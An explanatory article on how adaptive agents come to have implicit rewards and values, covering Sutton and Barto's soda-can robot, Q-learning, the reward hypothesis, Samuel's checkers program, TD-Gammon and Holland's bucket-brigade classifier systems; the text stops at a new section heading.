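# Implicitly defined reward in adaptive agents: what is rewarded when no one assigns the value

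## Reward, value and fitness, and what it means for them to be implicit

An adaptive agent is a living or artificial system that changes its behaviour according to how well that behaviour has worked. Examples include an animal learning where to find food and a program that gets better at a board game by playing it. Any such system needs a way to tell better from worse. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error, expresses this as a single number, the reward, and the usual account begins after someone has chosen it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, leaves the user to define the reward function. Many adaptive systems have no such user. Nobody assigned a number to the taste of sugar, and nobody can look up the true worth of a checkers position twenty moves from the end. Evaluation still happens in these cases, and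 people call it implicit, but they mean several different things by the word.

### The learning loop

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook sets out the problem in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. One example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The *state* given to the robot's learning component is only whether the battery is high or low. The *actions* available in either state are searching for cans and waiting for someone to bring one. When the battery is low, the robot can also return to its base and recharge. After each action the learner receives a number, the *reward signal*, which is +1 for each can, −3 if the battery dies during a search and someone has to rescue the robot, and zero otherwise. The learner then receives the new state and chooses again. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the learner's task is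 to find the policy that earns the most reward over the long run.

The action with the highest immediate reward is not always the best in the long run. The textbook leaves most of the quantities as letters, so this example assumes that a search brings in three cans on average and a wait brings in one. It also assumes that searching runs a high battery down to low half the time and a low battery dead half the time, with a reward of −3 for a dead battery. With a low battery, searching then earns ½ × 3 − ½ × 3 = 0 on average, waiting earns 1 and recharging earns 0, so waiting is best if only the next reward counts. The ranking changes if later rewards count too, with each further step worth 0.9 of the one before (the 0.9 is the *discount factor*, written γ) and the best choices made from then on. Recharging is then worth about 18.6, waiting 17.8 and searching 17.7. Recharging earns nothing itself,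 but it is the best choice because it leads to the high-battery state, which is worth about 20.7.

A *value function* is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a given state. The broader term *evaluation function* covers any rule that scores a state or position, whether a programmer wrote it, an animal inherited it or an agent learned it.

Nobody has to tell the robot the probabilities. A common method called Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s and revises it after every step:

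$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. In this example, every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5. If the robot recharges first, nothing changes, because the reward is zero and so is every estimate for the state it reaches. It then searches on a high battery and finds three cans, which raises the estimate for that action to 1.5. The next time it recharges, the estimate for recharging rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 0.68, as credit for the cans moves back one step to the action that leads to a high battery.

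This is a small instance of *credit assignment*, the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) describe two difficulties in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. A delayed reward reaches distant earlier states only slowly and weakly, and the agent has to find out which action in a long sequence was decisive. Their earlier survey, *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019), illustrates this with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The player moves between rooms and earns a reward only on finding an object or reaching the exit, so an agent that explores by trying random actions may never receive a reward to assign credit for.

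Sutton and Barto's chapter warns against remedying this by rewarding progress along the way, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose the game. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between using reward to define the task and using it as "bread crumbs" that make the task easier to learn. A value function also provides this kind of guidance, but it does so from the agent's own estimates. Estimates learned from other estimates need a fixed outside fact, here called an *anchor*, to constrain them. For the robot, the anchors are the cans and the rescues.

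### Where the reward signal comes from

An animal's own nervous system produces the reward signal when it eats, and how much the food counts for depends on how hungry the animal is. Diagrams of the agent-environment loop instead show the reward passing from the environment to the agent, and it is natural to read these two boxes as an animal and its surroundings. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) calls that reading seriously misleading for anyone who wants to relate the theory to real animals.

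They correct this by dividing the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the animal. The agent is only the part of the animal that makes decisions, and the internal environment is the rest of its body and brain, including the muscles and whatever evaluates the animal's condition and issues the reward signal. All of an animal's reward signals therefore arise inside the animal. The textbook draws the boundary in the same place, treating whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside it. In their lecture slides, Sutton and Barto add that a reinforcement-learning agent is not like a whole animal or robot, which contains many such agents along with other components.

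A reward signal is therefore different from a rewarding object. Singh and colleagues take this distinction from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who describes rewards as the objects or events that bring us back for more, and reward signals as what reward neurons in the brain produce. Animals that lack nothing will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain, which supplies a reward signal without a rewarding object. To turn a condition of the world or of its own body into a signal, an agent needs a *detector*, which can respond to the wrong thing. The textbook's requirement that the reward lie beyond the agent's arbitrary control is an assumption of the model that real agents can violate.

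*Internal* and *intrinsic* are easily confused, and neither means "implicit". An internal motivation is located inside the agent, while an intrinsic one leads the agent to do an activity for its own sake, as when a student does mathematics out of interest. Hunger, in Aubret and colleagues' example, is internal but extrinsic.

The detectors themselves come from a selection process, which uses a further kind of evaluation called *fitness*. In biology, fitness is how well an animal survives and reproduces; in a designed experiment, it is the score the experimenter uses to compare whole lifetimes. Fitness guides the *outer loop*, the slow process that selects among learners, whereas the reward signal drives the *inner loop* of learning within one life. As an illustration, Singh and colleagues suppose that fitness is the number of children an animal has. The most literal reward function would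 then give one unit at each birth and nothing at any other time, which would not help a young animal learn to feed itself. A reward for sweet tastes helps at once, even though sweetness is only loosely connected to having children. When Singh and colleagues had a computer search for good reward functions, they looked for signals that raised fitness in this indirect way.

### Three senses of "implicit"

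In the plainest sense, a quantity is implicit when no one has written it down as an objective. No one specified reproductive success as the objective of natural selection. Biologists can define and measure it, but natural selection ran for a very long time before they did.

A quantity may also be written down explicitly where the agent never observes it. In Singh and colleagues' simulations, the experimenters' code defined the fitness score, but the learner received only its reward signal. Abel and colleagues use this arrangement in a thought experiment in which Alice has a task in mind for Bob to learn. Alice may know every detail of the environment, while Bob receives only a stream of observations and rewards, so the task is explicit to her but hidden from him.

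An observer can infer other quantities only from behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this formally by taking a record of what a demonstrator did and finding the reward function it was maximising. Abel and colleagues note that the answer is often a whole class of reward functions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that any fixed choice of actions can be made optimal by giving zero for the chosen action in each state and −1 for every other. For the can-collecting robot, a reward of zero for searching on a high battery and recharging on a low one, with −1 for anything else, produces exactly the same policy as the rewards based on cans and rescues, even though it doesn't depend on cans. So the claim that a system "behaves as if it were maximising something" is nearly empty by itself. It gains content when the proposed quantity also predicts what the system will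 do in circumstances where rival candidates predict different behaviour, such as an office with no cans left.

These senses can overlap, but a system can also be implicit in one sense and explicit in another. A *figure of merit* is the quantity by which someone or something judges a system's performance. An *implicit figure of merit* is one that adaptation tends to raise although it is nowhere written down as the objective. The robot has one, even though its programmer explicitly wrote down the numbers for cans and rescues and the rule for strengthening actions. It gets no reward for recharging, yet training produces a robot that recharges whenever its battery is low. An untrained robot choosing at random among its three options would do so only a third of the time. An agent that has to keep internal reservoirs from running dry can show the contrast more sharply, with an explicit rule for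 strengthening single actions and no mention anywhere of staying alive. Whether the objective of such a system is explicit depends on which level the question is about.

### The reward hypothesis

All of this assumes that a single number per step can express a goal. Sutton named this assumption the *reward hypothesis*: everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of one received number. In their slides, Sutton and Barto write that such a number is "maybe not" an adequate notion of a goal, "but it is surprisingly flexible".

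Abel and colleagues looked for goals that cannot be expressed by Markov reward functions, which depend only on the current step and not on earlier history. They let Alice specify her task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories, and proved that each kind includes tasks that no such function can express. The smallest interesting example has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts only the two policies that take a different action in each state. A reward that makes both policies optimal must make both actions equally good in both states, so the policies that repeat one action are also optimal. For a similar reason, no Markov reward function can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid.

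The problem is limited, since adding information to the state can sometimes solve it. In the grid example, the state records only the agent's position, and adding the direction of its last move lets a Markov reward penalise turning. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that takes any task of their three kinds in a finite environment and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A less famous theorem in the same paper seems more troubling in practice. It shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them, so Alice has to know which environment Bob will be in before she chooses his reward.

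Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked for the exact conditions. They treat a goal as a preference ordering over histories, the sequences of observations and actions an agent might live through, and over gambles between histories. The hypothesis then holds for Markov rewards if and only if the ordering obeys five axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options there is a verdict, which may be indifference.
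- Transitivity: preferences do not run in a circle.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same third option at the same odds.
- Continuity: for any three options in order of preference, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the difference between them by a fixed factor that depends only on that step.

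The first four axioms are the classical ones of expected utility, and they yield a score for whole histories. One could define reward as the change in that score at each step, but computing it might require remembering everything that had happened. With the fifth axiom, the score u can be written as u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where t is one step and h is the history that follows it. The reward r then depends only on the current step, so computing it requires no memory of earlier ones.

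People dispute some of these axioms. Completeness rules out goals with parts that cannot be compared, a restriction that *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) asks the field to acknowledge. Biology gives a reason to doubt independence. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) grants that a fixed formula can combine several bodily drives into one number, but argues that a drive works more like a minimum to satisfy than a sum to maximise. For example, an animal might gather as much food as possible provided its expected water balance stays at or above zero. Plan A brings 1 food and 0 water. Plan B brings 5 food and −1 water, which breaks the condition, so the animal prefers A. Suppose each plan is now mixed, on a coin toss, with a trip to the river worth 0 food and +1 water. Both mixtures meet the condition, and the animal prefers the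 one containing B because it brings an average of 2.5 food against 0.5. This violates independence, which says that mixing both plans with the same alternative in the same proportion cannot reverse the preference between them.

The mathematics is right, and Bowling and colleagues give an example of the same form. The example is less convincing as an account of lethal limits. An animal dies when its actual water runs out, not when its average across possible lives does, and an ordinary reward signal can represent death as the end of all further reward. The example is a stronger objection to the hypothesis when the goal really is a constraint on averages, such as a cap on a fleet's expected emissions.

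*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats what a reward can express as one of several questions to ask about a way of writing down goals. Where the reward comes from is another, and the theorem by Bowling and colleagues does not address it. They allow the signal to be computed by the agent from its own observations or supplied by a designer, but in both cases they start with a finished preference ordering and prove that a matching reward exists. A checkers program in the middle of a game has no such ordering over positions. It has the rules, a result that may be forty moves away, and whatever rough scoring of the board it can work out in the meantime.

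## Samuel's checkers program: judging a position by later positions

Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes a program for an IBM computer that improved its own scoring of the board as it played. Samuel gave it the rules and a list of features that might matter, such as control of the centre, but not how much each feature mattered or whether it was good or bad. After eight or ten hours of machine time, the program could play better than he could. It learned by treating later positions as evidence about earlier ones. This works well but leaves open what connects any of the scores to winning.

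### Scoring and searching

The program scored a position s with a weighted sum:

$$V(s) = m(s) + w_1 f_1(s) + \dots + w_{16} f_{16}(s)$$

Here m(s) is the piece advantage, which counts a king as one and a half ordinary men. Each f is the difference between the two sides on some feature of the board, and each w is that feature's weight. One feature counts the squares a side can move to. Another counts the single empty squares that separate two of its pieces along a diagonal. Samuel listed 38 features besides the piece advantage. The program used 16 at a time, kept the other 22 in reserve, and regularly replaced a feature that had proved uninformative.

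To choose a move, the program listed its legal moves, the opponent's replies and the moves after those. It looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and up to 20 when captures were pending. It scored the boards at the end of each line and worked backwards, taking the highest score on its own turns and the lowest on the opponent's. Suppose the opponent's replies to one move lead to scores of +8 and −5, and the replies to another lead to +3 and +1. The opponent would choose the −5 after the first move and the +1 after the second, so the program plays the second move and gives the current position a *backed-up score* of +1.

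### Learning from the difference

A backed-up score is usually more reliable than a direct one, because the search has already worked through the next few exchanges. Samuel used it to correct the weights. On each turn, the program compared the current backed-up score with the score it had computed directly for the board on its previous turn:

$$\delta = V_{\text{backed-up}}(s') - V(s)$$

A positive δ suggests that the earlier score was too low, so the features that had raised it should have counted for more. A negative δ suggests the opposite. For each feature, the program kept a running average, counting +1 when the feature's contribution had the same sign as δ and −1 when it had the opposite sign. A new feature's average started at zero, as if the program had already used the feature 16 times, so a first match raised the average only to 1/16. The features with the highest averages received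 the largest weights, and a negative average reversed a feature's sign.

The weights were powers of two, so they varied widely. After 42 games in one series, the largest weight was 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, for a feature that combined mobility and control of the centre. The twelfth largest was 16.

Samuel tested this by having a learning copy of the program, Alpha, play a copy called Beta, whose weights stayed fixed during each game. In the first 28 games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12. Its play was extremely poor at the start, but by the end observers described it as "a better-than-average player". The learning was erratic, and at least 20 different features held the largest weight at some point. After several changes to the program, Alpha won 18 of another 28 games, lost four and drew six. Samuel warned against strictly comparing the two series, partly because a programming error had stopped Beta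 from adopting Alpha's weights during part of the second.

The program later became famous for beating Robert Nealey in 1962. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* calls Nealey a "self-described" checkers master. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* says that Samuel's work left a false impression that checkers was solved. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), Samuel still described the program as unable to outplay masters.

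### What tied the score to winning

The rule for changing weights made earlier scores agree with later ones. The same weights produced both scores, and the rule contained no reward for winning. Samuel explained in a note that the program might therefore keep only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. Its scores would then agree perfectly but have nothing to do with good play.

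He relied on the piece advantage to prevent this. The program computed that term separately and could not change its weight. Samuel described the term's sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that defined the task. If he had reversed it, the program would have learned to play "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces.

Sutton and Barto argue in their textbook that the fixed term made useless evaluations less likely but didn't rule them out, because the adjustable features could in principle cancel the piece advantage and leave a constant total. They connect this to some of Samuel's self-play runs, in which the program got worse with experience and improved again only after its largest weight was reset to zero. Samuel thought the program had become stuck on a local peak, where any small change to the weights made play worse. Sutton and Barto suggest that it may instead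 have settled on an evaluation that was consistent with itself but had little to do with winning.

The 1959 paper doesn't settle the question. Exact cancellation looks difficult in this program because none of the adjustable features Samuel defines is a simple count of pieces. The rule also gave the leading adjustable feature a prescribed maximum weight, so the weights could not all shrink to zero. But an evaluation can be nearly useless without being exactly constant. Alpha's losses to Beta are poor evidence either way, because Beta played with weights that had won for Alpha earlier. Alpha lost five of the last seven games in the first series, while observers' opinion of its play was improving.

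Game results did affect learning, but more slowly. When Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta adopted its weights, though in the second series Alpha first needed a majority of wins. When Alpha lost or was behind, it received a black mark, and after about three of these the program automatically set Alpha's leading weight to zero. In this crude outer loop, results determined which weights were kept, while the inner loop adjusted them during play. The search also tested separately for a side that could not move, which ends the game, so a win within the search's range could presumably affect δ. Sutton and Barto's remark that the method gave final positions no special treatment is therefore a little too strong for the program as a whole.

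Popular accounts sometimes describe a reward based on wins and losses that the program did not have. IBM's history, for example, says that the program recorded whether each position eventually led to a win or a loss. But according to Samuel's paper, the version that memorised positions stored about 53,000 of them, each with its backed-up score.

The weakness showed most clearly at the end of the game. After 28 games, the version that adjusted weights had still not learned to win with two kings against one in a double corner, where a lone king can shelter. The piece advantage in such an ending stays the same until the last capture, so the fixed term gives no guidance on how to finish. The memorising version had a related problem. Every move from a won ending could lead to another won ending, so its scores did not favour a quick win. Samuel gave it what he called a sense of direction by shrinking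 a score slightly each time the search passed it back a move, much as a discount factor would, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one.

### The constant solution

Suppose the only requirement is that each position has the same value as the one that follows it:

$$V(s) = V(s')$$

If V(s) = c for every position, then V(s′) − V(s) = 0 for any c. A program that values every position at 0.4 therefore has no error to learn from and no reason to prefer one move to another. Discounting doesn't solve this. If the requirement is V(s) = 0.9 V(s′), the only constant that satisfies it is zero, and valuing every position at zero is just as useless.

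Fixing the values of finished games, for example at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, prevents the evaluation function from giving every position the same value.

In a simple example, position A leads to B, B leads to C, and the game then ends in a win. The program initially estimates their values at 0.2 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. In each game, it moves each estimate halfway towards the value of the next position, starting with A. After the first game, A is at 0.4 and B is at 0.5. C moves to 0.7 if the win is worth 1, but stays at 0.4 if the win has no fixed value, because there is then nothing to move it towards.

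| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guesses | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| No fixed value, after 1 game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| No fixed value, after 10 games | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Win fixed at 1, after 1 game | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Win fixed at 1, after 10 games | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Without an anchor, all three estimates settle at 0.4 because that was the first guess for C. They would settle there even if every game ended in a loss. With the anchor, the win changes the estimate for C in the first game, B in the second and A in the third. If C led to a win in only three games out of four, many small corrections would bring all three estimates close to 0.75, the probability of winning.

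Samuel's piece advantage falls between these two cases. It is a fact about the board that the program cannot change by adjusting its weights, but it measures material rather than the result of the game. A language model that learns from the majority vote of its own answers has a similar problem, since its answers can agree and still be wrong.

### Later programs with an anchor

Sutton (1988) introduced the name *temporal-difference learning* for methods that learn from the difference between successive predictions, and gave the first formal results about them. Gerald Tesauro, who wrote the backgammon program TD-Gammon, counts Samuel's program as an early example. In its simplest form, the rule is:

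$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

The symbols mean the same as in the Q-learning rule for the can-collecting robot. The value after the end of the game is zero by definition. In the chain above, r would be 1 on the last step and 0 on the others, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Samuel's rule had no r term. Sutton points out that this kind of learning needs no special teacher, because the training examples come straight from the sequence of experience. But if the aim is to win, it does need some signal that distinguishes a win from a loss.

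TD-Gammon received that signal from the rules of backgammon. Its reward was zero on every step except a winning one, and a neural network learned to estimate the probability of winning from each position. The first version began with random weights and almost no knowledge beyond the rules. Its early games against itself lasted hundreds or thousands of moves before one side won, almost by accident. A reward for winning helps only if play reaches a win, and in backgammon even very bad play eventually did. After about 300,000 games, the program played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, including one that had learned from experts' moves. Later versions added expert features and a short search, and played close to the level of the best humans.

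AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 for chess, shogi and Go, ties its evaluation to results more directly than Samuel's program did. It plays against itself, scores each finished game as a win, a draw or a loss, and trains its value estimate for every position in the game towards that score. It uses search to choose better moves, as Samuel's program did, but not to set the target for the value estimate.

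### How much a result can teach

Even when a game's final result defines winning, credit assignment is difficult because the result doesn't show which moves deserve credit. John Holland's *Studying Complex Adaptive Systems* (2006) illustrates this with chess and Go. After a long sequence of moves, the player learns only whether the game is won or lost, and perhaps by how much. The player isn't told which "stage-setting" moves made the later success possible. Some of these moves look bad at the time, such as giving up a piece early for a better position later.

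Samuel had met the same difficulty in his learning rule. The program ignored small values of δ, so it credited positions that allowed spectacular moves instead of the earlier ones where the groundwork was laid. He extended the comparison back over several moves until δ became large enough to count, but acknowledged that this might credit a position that was too early. Holland's own remedy, the bucket brigade, also passes credit backwards one step at a time.

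Oliver Selfridge and Wallace Feurzeig, two early researchers in artificial intelligence, put a number on this limitation. A win or a loss carries at most one bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, whereas subgoals can provide information at every move. Allowing draws raises the limit only to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Samuel's early test games averaged 68 moves, 34 for each side, so one bit per game comes to about 0.03 bits for each of the learner's moves. His rule changed the scoring about 20 times a game, which is probably part of the reason the program improved so much in 28 games, while TD-Gammon needed hundreds of thousands. The comparison is loose, because Samuel also supplied well-chosen features, while TD-Gammon's first version had to find its own.

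The argument is right about how often a learner can receive a correction, but less convincing about how much information those corrections carry about winning. When Samuel's search finds that a move gains a piece, the program learns something about material. This helps it win only if material is worth having, and neither the search nor the weight-update rule can establish that. When sacrificing a piece would win the game, a subgoal of keeping pieces gives an immediate, clear signal against the winning move.

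A subgoal therefore needs a value of its own. Samuel took this value from human knowledge of checkers, but a program can also learn it from play. In one experiment, a chess program that scored positions by material alone learned the value of each piece through temporal-difference learning in games against itself. After about 2,000 games, its values were at least as good as the beginner's rule of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A learner with such values can use them at every move, so it applies what it learned from the results of many earlier games long before the current one ends.

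Samuel similarly wrote that a programmer who did not know the sign of the piece advantage could find it by running tests. The sign is a single bit, and it determines whether the program learns checkers or give-away checkers from the 20 or so corrections in each game.

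## Holland's agents with internal reservoirs

An animal looking for food and water has no final score to wait for, unlike a checkers player. John Holland, the University of Michigan computer scientist who invented genetic algorithms, designed an artificial agent for this situation. The agent in his 2006 paper has *reservoirs* that stand for needs such as food and shelter. The reservoirs drain all the time, and the agent does well if it keeps refilling them.

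### Rules, signals and reservoirs

The agent is a *classifier system*, a collection of if-then rules (the classifiers) that interact through a shared list of signals. In Holland's simplest version, each signal is a string of ones and zeros. Each condition in a rule is a pattern in which # matches either digit, so the signal 10011 fits the conditions 1#### and 10#11 but not 0####. When signals on the list match all of a rule's conditions, the rule can post a new signal, which may match the conditions of other rules.

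The agent's detectors add signals to the list, and its *effectors* turn signals into actions such as moving. A signal lasts for one time step unless a rule posts it again. Each reservoir typically drains at a constant rate, and certain actions in the right places refill it. When a reservoir is nearly empty, a low-reservoir signal keeps appearing on the list.

One rule might read "if water is low and the stream is on the left, turn left". The low-water warning makes this rule eligible to act. It is neither a reward nor a punishment, because the agent doesn't strengthen or weaken any rule when the warning appears.

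Holland judges the agent's performance by how efficiently it fills its reservoirs, and concludes, "Fitness is thus implicitly defined." He gives no formula for efficiency, and the agent never calculates it. The agent does have an explicit procedure for giving credit to its rules.

### The bucket brigade

Every rule has a *strength*, a number meant to reflect how much the rule has contributed to the agent's success. Holland called the main procedure for updating strengths the bucket brigade. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes it as a market in which rules buy and sell signals.

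Several rules may be eligible at once, and they compete by bidding. A rule's bid is

$$b = c\,r\,s$$

where s is its strength, r is the number of positions in its condition that are not #, and c is a small constant such as 1/8. A more specific rule bids a larger share of its strength, on the assumption that a rule that demands more information is more likely to suit the situation. The highest bidders win and post their signals. Each winner loses the amount of its bid, which goes to the rules that posted the signals it matched. If another rule uses the winner's signal on the next step, the winner collects that rule's bid. When an action fills a reservoir, the rules that triggered the action also receive a payoff. For each rule that wins, the update is therefore:

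$$s \leftarrow s - b + \text{bids received} + \text{payoff}$$

Suppose that rule A turns the agent towards a stream, rule B walks to it and rule C drinks. Each rule bids a tenth of its strength, and drinking pays 50. C stops changing when its bid equals its payoff:

$$0.1\,s_C = 50, \qquad s_C = \frac{50}{0.1} = 500$$

C then pays 50 to B on every run, so B also settles at 500. B's bid of 50 brings A to 500 in the same way, and the result is the same for every rule in a longer chain. If every rule starts at 100, the strengths develop as follows:

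| Runs completed | A (turns) | B (walks) | C (drinks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111 | 208 |
| 10 | 128 | 206 | 361 |
| 50 | 455 | 486 | 498 |
| 100 | 499 | 500 | 500 |

The bids behave like the values in temporal-difference learning. If b′ is the amount a rule has just received, whether from the next rule or from the payoff, then its new bid is

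$$b_{\text{new}} = b + 0.1\,(b' - b)$$

This is the temporal-difference rule with α = 0.1 and no discounting. Forrest and Mitchell (2016) report that Holland credited Samuel's checkers program as a key inspiration. Unlike Samuel's rule, the bucket brigade includes a payoff, which anchors the strengths. If drinking stopped filling the reservoir, C would lose a tenth of its strength on each run, and its falling bids would lower the strength of B and then of A.

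Two rules that trigger only each other could still escape the anchor by passing the same 50 back and forth forever, much as a checkers program could give every position the same value. Holland considered a different kind of parasite, a rule that posts B's signal without walking to the stream. C acts only if it detects the water as well as receiving the signal, so the parasite loses its bid and gets nothing back. At a bid fraction of 0.1, it would lose more than half its strength after seven such failures. Holland mentioned, but did not analyse, the possibility that the parasite becomes active at the same moment as B, in which case C would pay them both.

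### Why long chains fail

Holland acknowledged that credit takes about n runs to travel back n steps. Only a tiny amount has arrived by then. In the example, C makes half of its eventual gain within seven runs, but the first rule in a chain of 20 would need almost 200 runs to do the same.

Later changes fade in the same way. If the stream once yields 100 instead of 50, C's strength rises by 10%, to 550. On the next run B rises by 1%, to 505, and on the run after that A rises by 0.1%, to 500.5. Justin Smith's *Subjective Expectations in Learning Classifier Systems* (2008) derives a general formula for this fading. Rick Riolo had shown in 1987 that a larger bid fraction carries changes further back. However, a larger fraction also makes the rules nearest the payoff respond more strongly to chance variation.

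Holland's remedy was a rule that stays active throughout a long activity. In his example, the steps for going home depend on where the car is and which errands remain, but one general "going home" rule stays active until arrival. Arrival strengthens this rule, and the next time the plan starts, the general rule passes some of the gain directly to the rule that started the plan. This works only if the agent already has a suitable general rule. Wilson (1987), in *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, proposed arranging behaviour in modules, so that each chain along which credit passes stays short even when the whole sequence of actions is long.

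Booker (1988), in *Classifier Systems that Learn Internal World Models*, wanted learning to depend less on payoffs. His program GOFER built a model of a simple two-dimensional world and learned whenever the model was inadequate for choosing what to do. An agent can learn from such failures before it finds any food.

Long chains could also cause sudden breakdowns. In *Adding Temporary Memory to ZCS*, Cliff and Ross (1995) rebuilt Stewart Wilson's simplified classifier system, in which a simulated creature looks for food among trees on a grid. The creature soon moved almost optimally on a small map, but when food took more actions to reach, the system became less stable and its performance sometimes collapsed. Cliff and Ross attributed this partly to how the system created new rules and partly to over-general rules, which apply even in places where their action is wrong.

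In Holland's version, general rules have an extra advantage. Rules compete by bidding, and a genetic algorithm creates new rules by recombining the strongest existing ones. Suppose a specific rule bids a tenth of its strength, a general rule bids a twentieth, and each earns 50 whenever it wins. The specific rule's strength settles at 500 and the general rule's at 1,000. Both then bid 50, so the specific rule loses the bidding advantage Holland intended it to have. The general rule also has twice the strength, which favors it when the genetic algorithm selects parents. A rule's strength, which was meant to measure its usefulness, therefore also depends on how specific the rule is.

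Cliff and Ross suggested selecting rules by how accurately they predict their payoff. Justin Smith objects that a rule's expectations need to produce successful behaviour but don't have to be accurate. His argument is theoretical, and Cliff and Ross said only that accuracy might help. Both proposals replace one explicit score for rules with another, and neither defines what it means for the whole agent to fill its reservoirs efficiently.

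### Food against water

Efficiency has a fairly clear meaning with a single reservoir, but a second reservoir makes it ambiguous. Suppose an agent has a shelter with food 2 steps away on one side and water 6 steps away on the other. It returns to the shelter after every visit, so a food trip takes 4 steps and a water trip takes 12. Each visit adds 30 units to one reservoir. Both reservoirs start with 30 units, lose 1 unit per step and never overflow.

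One possible routine alternates between food and water, and another makes three food trips for every water trip. Over 48 steps, the gains are:

| Routine | Food | Water | Total | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | 90 | 90 | 180 | 90 |
| Three food trips per water trip | 180 | 60 | 240 | 60 |

Each reservoir loses 48 units in that time, so both routines meet both needs. The food-heavy routine gathers more in total, while alternating keeps the scarcer supply higher. Holland's definition doesn't determine which routine is more efficient.

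An observer can infer the relative value of water and food from the agent's behaviour. One water trip takes as long as three food trips, so an agent that chooses to alternate acts as if a unit of water were worth at least three units of food, and one that chooses the food-heavy routine acts as if it were worth at most three. To test whether the agent is acting on such a valuation or following a fixed habit, the observer could move the water to four steps from the shelter, where a water trip takes only as long as two food trips. An agent that valued water at 2.5 units of food would then switch from the food-heavy routine to alternating, whereas an agent following a fixed habit would not.

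The bucket brigade can produce such an exchange rate without anyone choosing it. Suppose that a visit to either place earns a reward of 50, that both warnings are on whenever the agent is in its shelter, and that a larger bid makes a rule more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it, as in the systems Booker describes. The rules that start the two trips both settle at a strength of 500, because the bucket brigade doesn't discount for distance. They bid the same amount and win equally often, so the agent makes as many water trips as food trips. It therefore acts as if water were worth at least three times as much as food, a ratio that comes from the map and that nobody entered into the program.

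Discounting would change the behaviour. The system that Cliff and Ross tested multiplied credit by 0.71 for each step back from the reward. Water is four steps further away than food, and 0.71⁴ is about 0.25, so the rule that starts the food trip would be about four times as strong as the rule that starts the water trip. If a rule's chance of winning were proportional to its strength, the agent would make about four food trips for every water trip. A designer might choose the discount factor to make learning work well and unintentionally determine how thirsty the agent gets.

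### Is implicit reward only hidden design?

Someone still has to choose the reservoirs, how fast they drain and when the warnings appear. One could therefore object that the designer did assign the value, only less openly than by writing a reward function. Some of the literature supports this objection. Holland himself compares fitness in biology to profit in economics and the objective function in control theory, and describes all three as values assigned to predetermined goals. Justin Smith describes the environment of a classifier system as rewarding "a set of desired behaviors", which implies that someone desires them.

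One reply is that reservoirs and drain rates determine what the agent needs, but which actions are good also depends on the world, so the designer may not know them in advance. For example, turning left at the shelter is useful while the water is on the left. If the water moves, or another agent drinks it first, turning left wastes time, even though the designer hasn't changed the reservoirs or their drain rates.

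This reply works well for reservoirs and drain rates, but it doesn't cover the payoff. Holland's 2006 paper says that filling a reservoir strengthens the rules responsible, but not by how much, so a designer has to assign the payoff, as with any ordinary reward. If a drink has a payoff of 150 and a meal has a payoff of 50, the rule that starts the water trip settles at a strength of 1,500 and bids three times as much as the food rule.

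Holland's agent therefore has both an explicit reward and an implicit fitness, and the two can conflict. An agent that earned 50 for every visit to the food, even with a full food reservoir, could keep collecting rewards while its water ran out. Rules that depend on the warnings make this less likely. A reward that grew with the amount missing from the reservoir would also help, as in drive-reduction theories of animal learning, which tie reward to need.

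Lane (1992), in *Artificial Worlds and Economics*, distinguishes what a designer built into an artificial world from what emerged in it. Among other requirements, a property is emergent only if no argument much shorter than running the program would predict it. The threefold exchange rate fails this test because a few lines of arithmetic predict it. But the designer may neither want nor notice a consequence that is easy to predict. The objection is right that design decisions help determine what an agent favours, but goes too far in treating everything that follows from those decisions as the designer's own preference.

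### What Echo favoured

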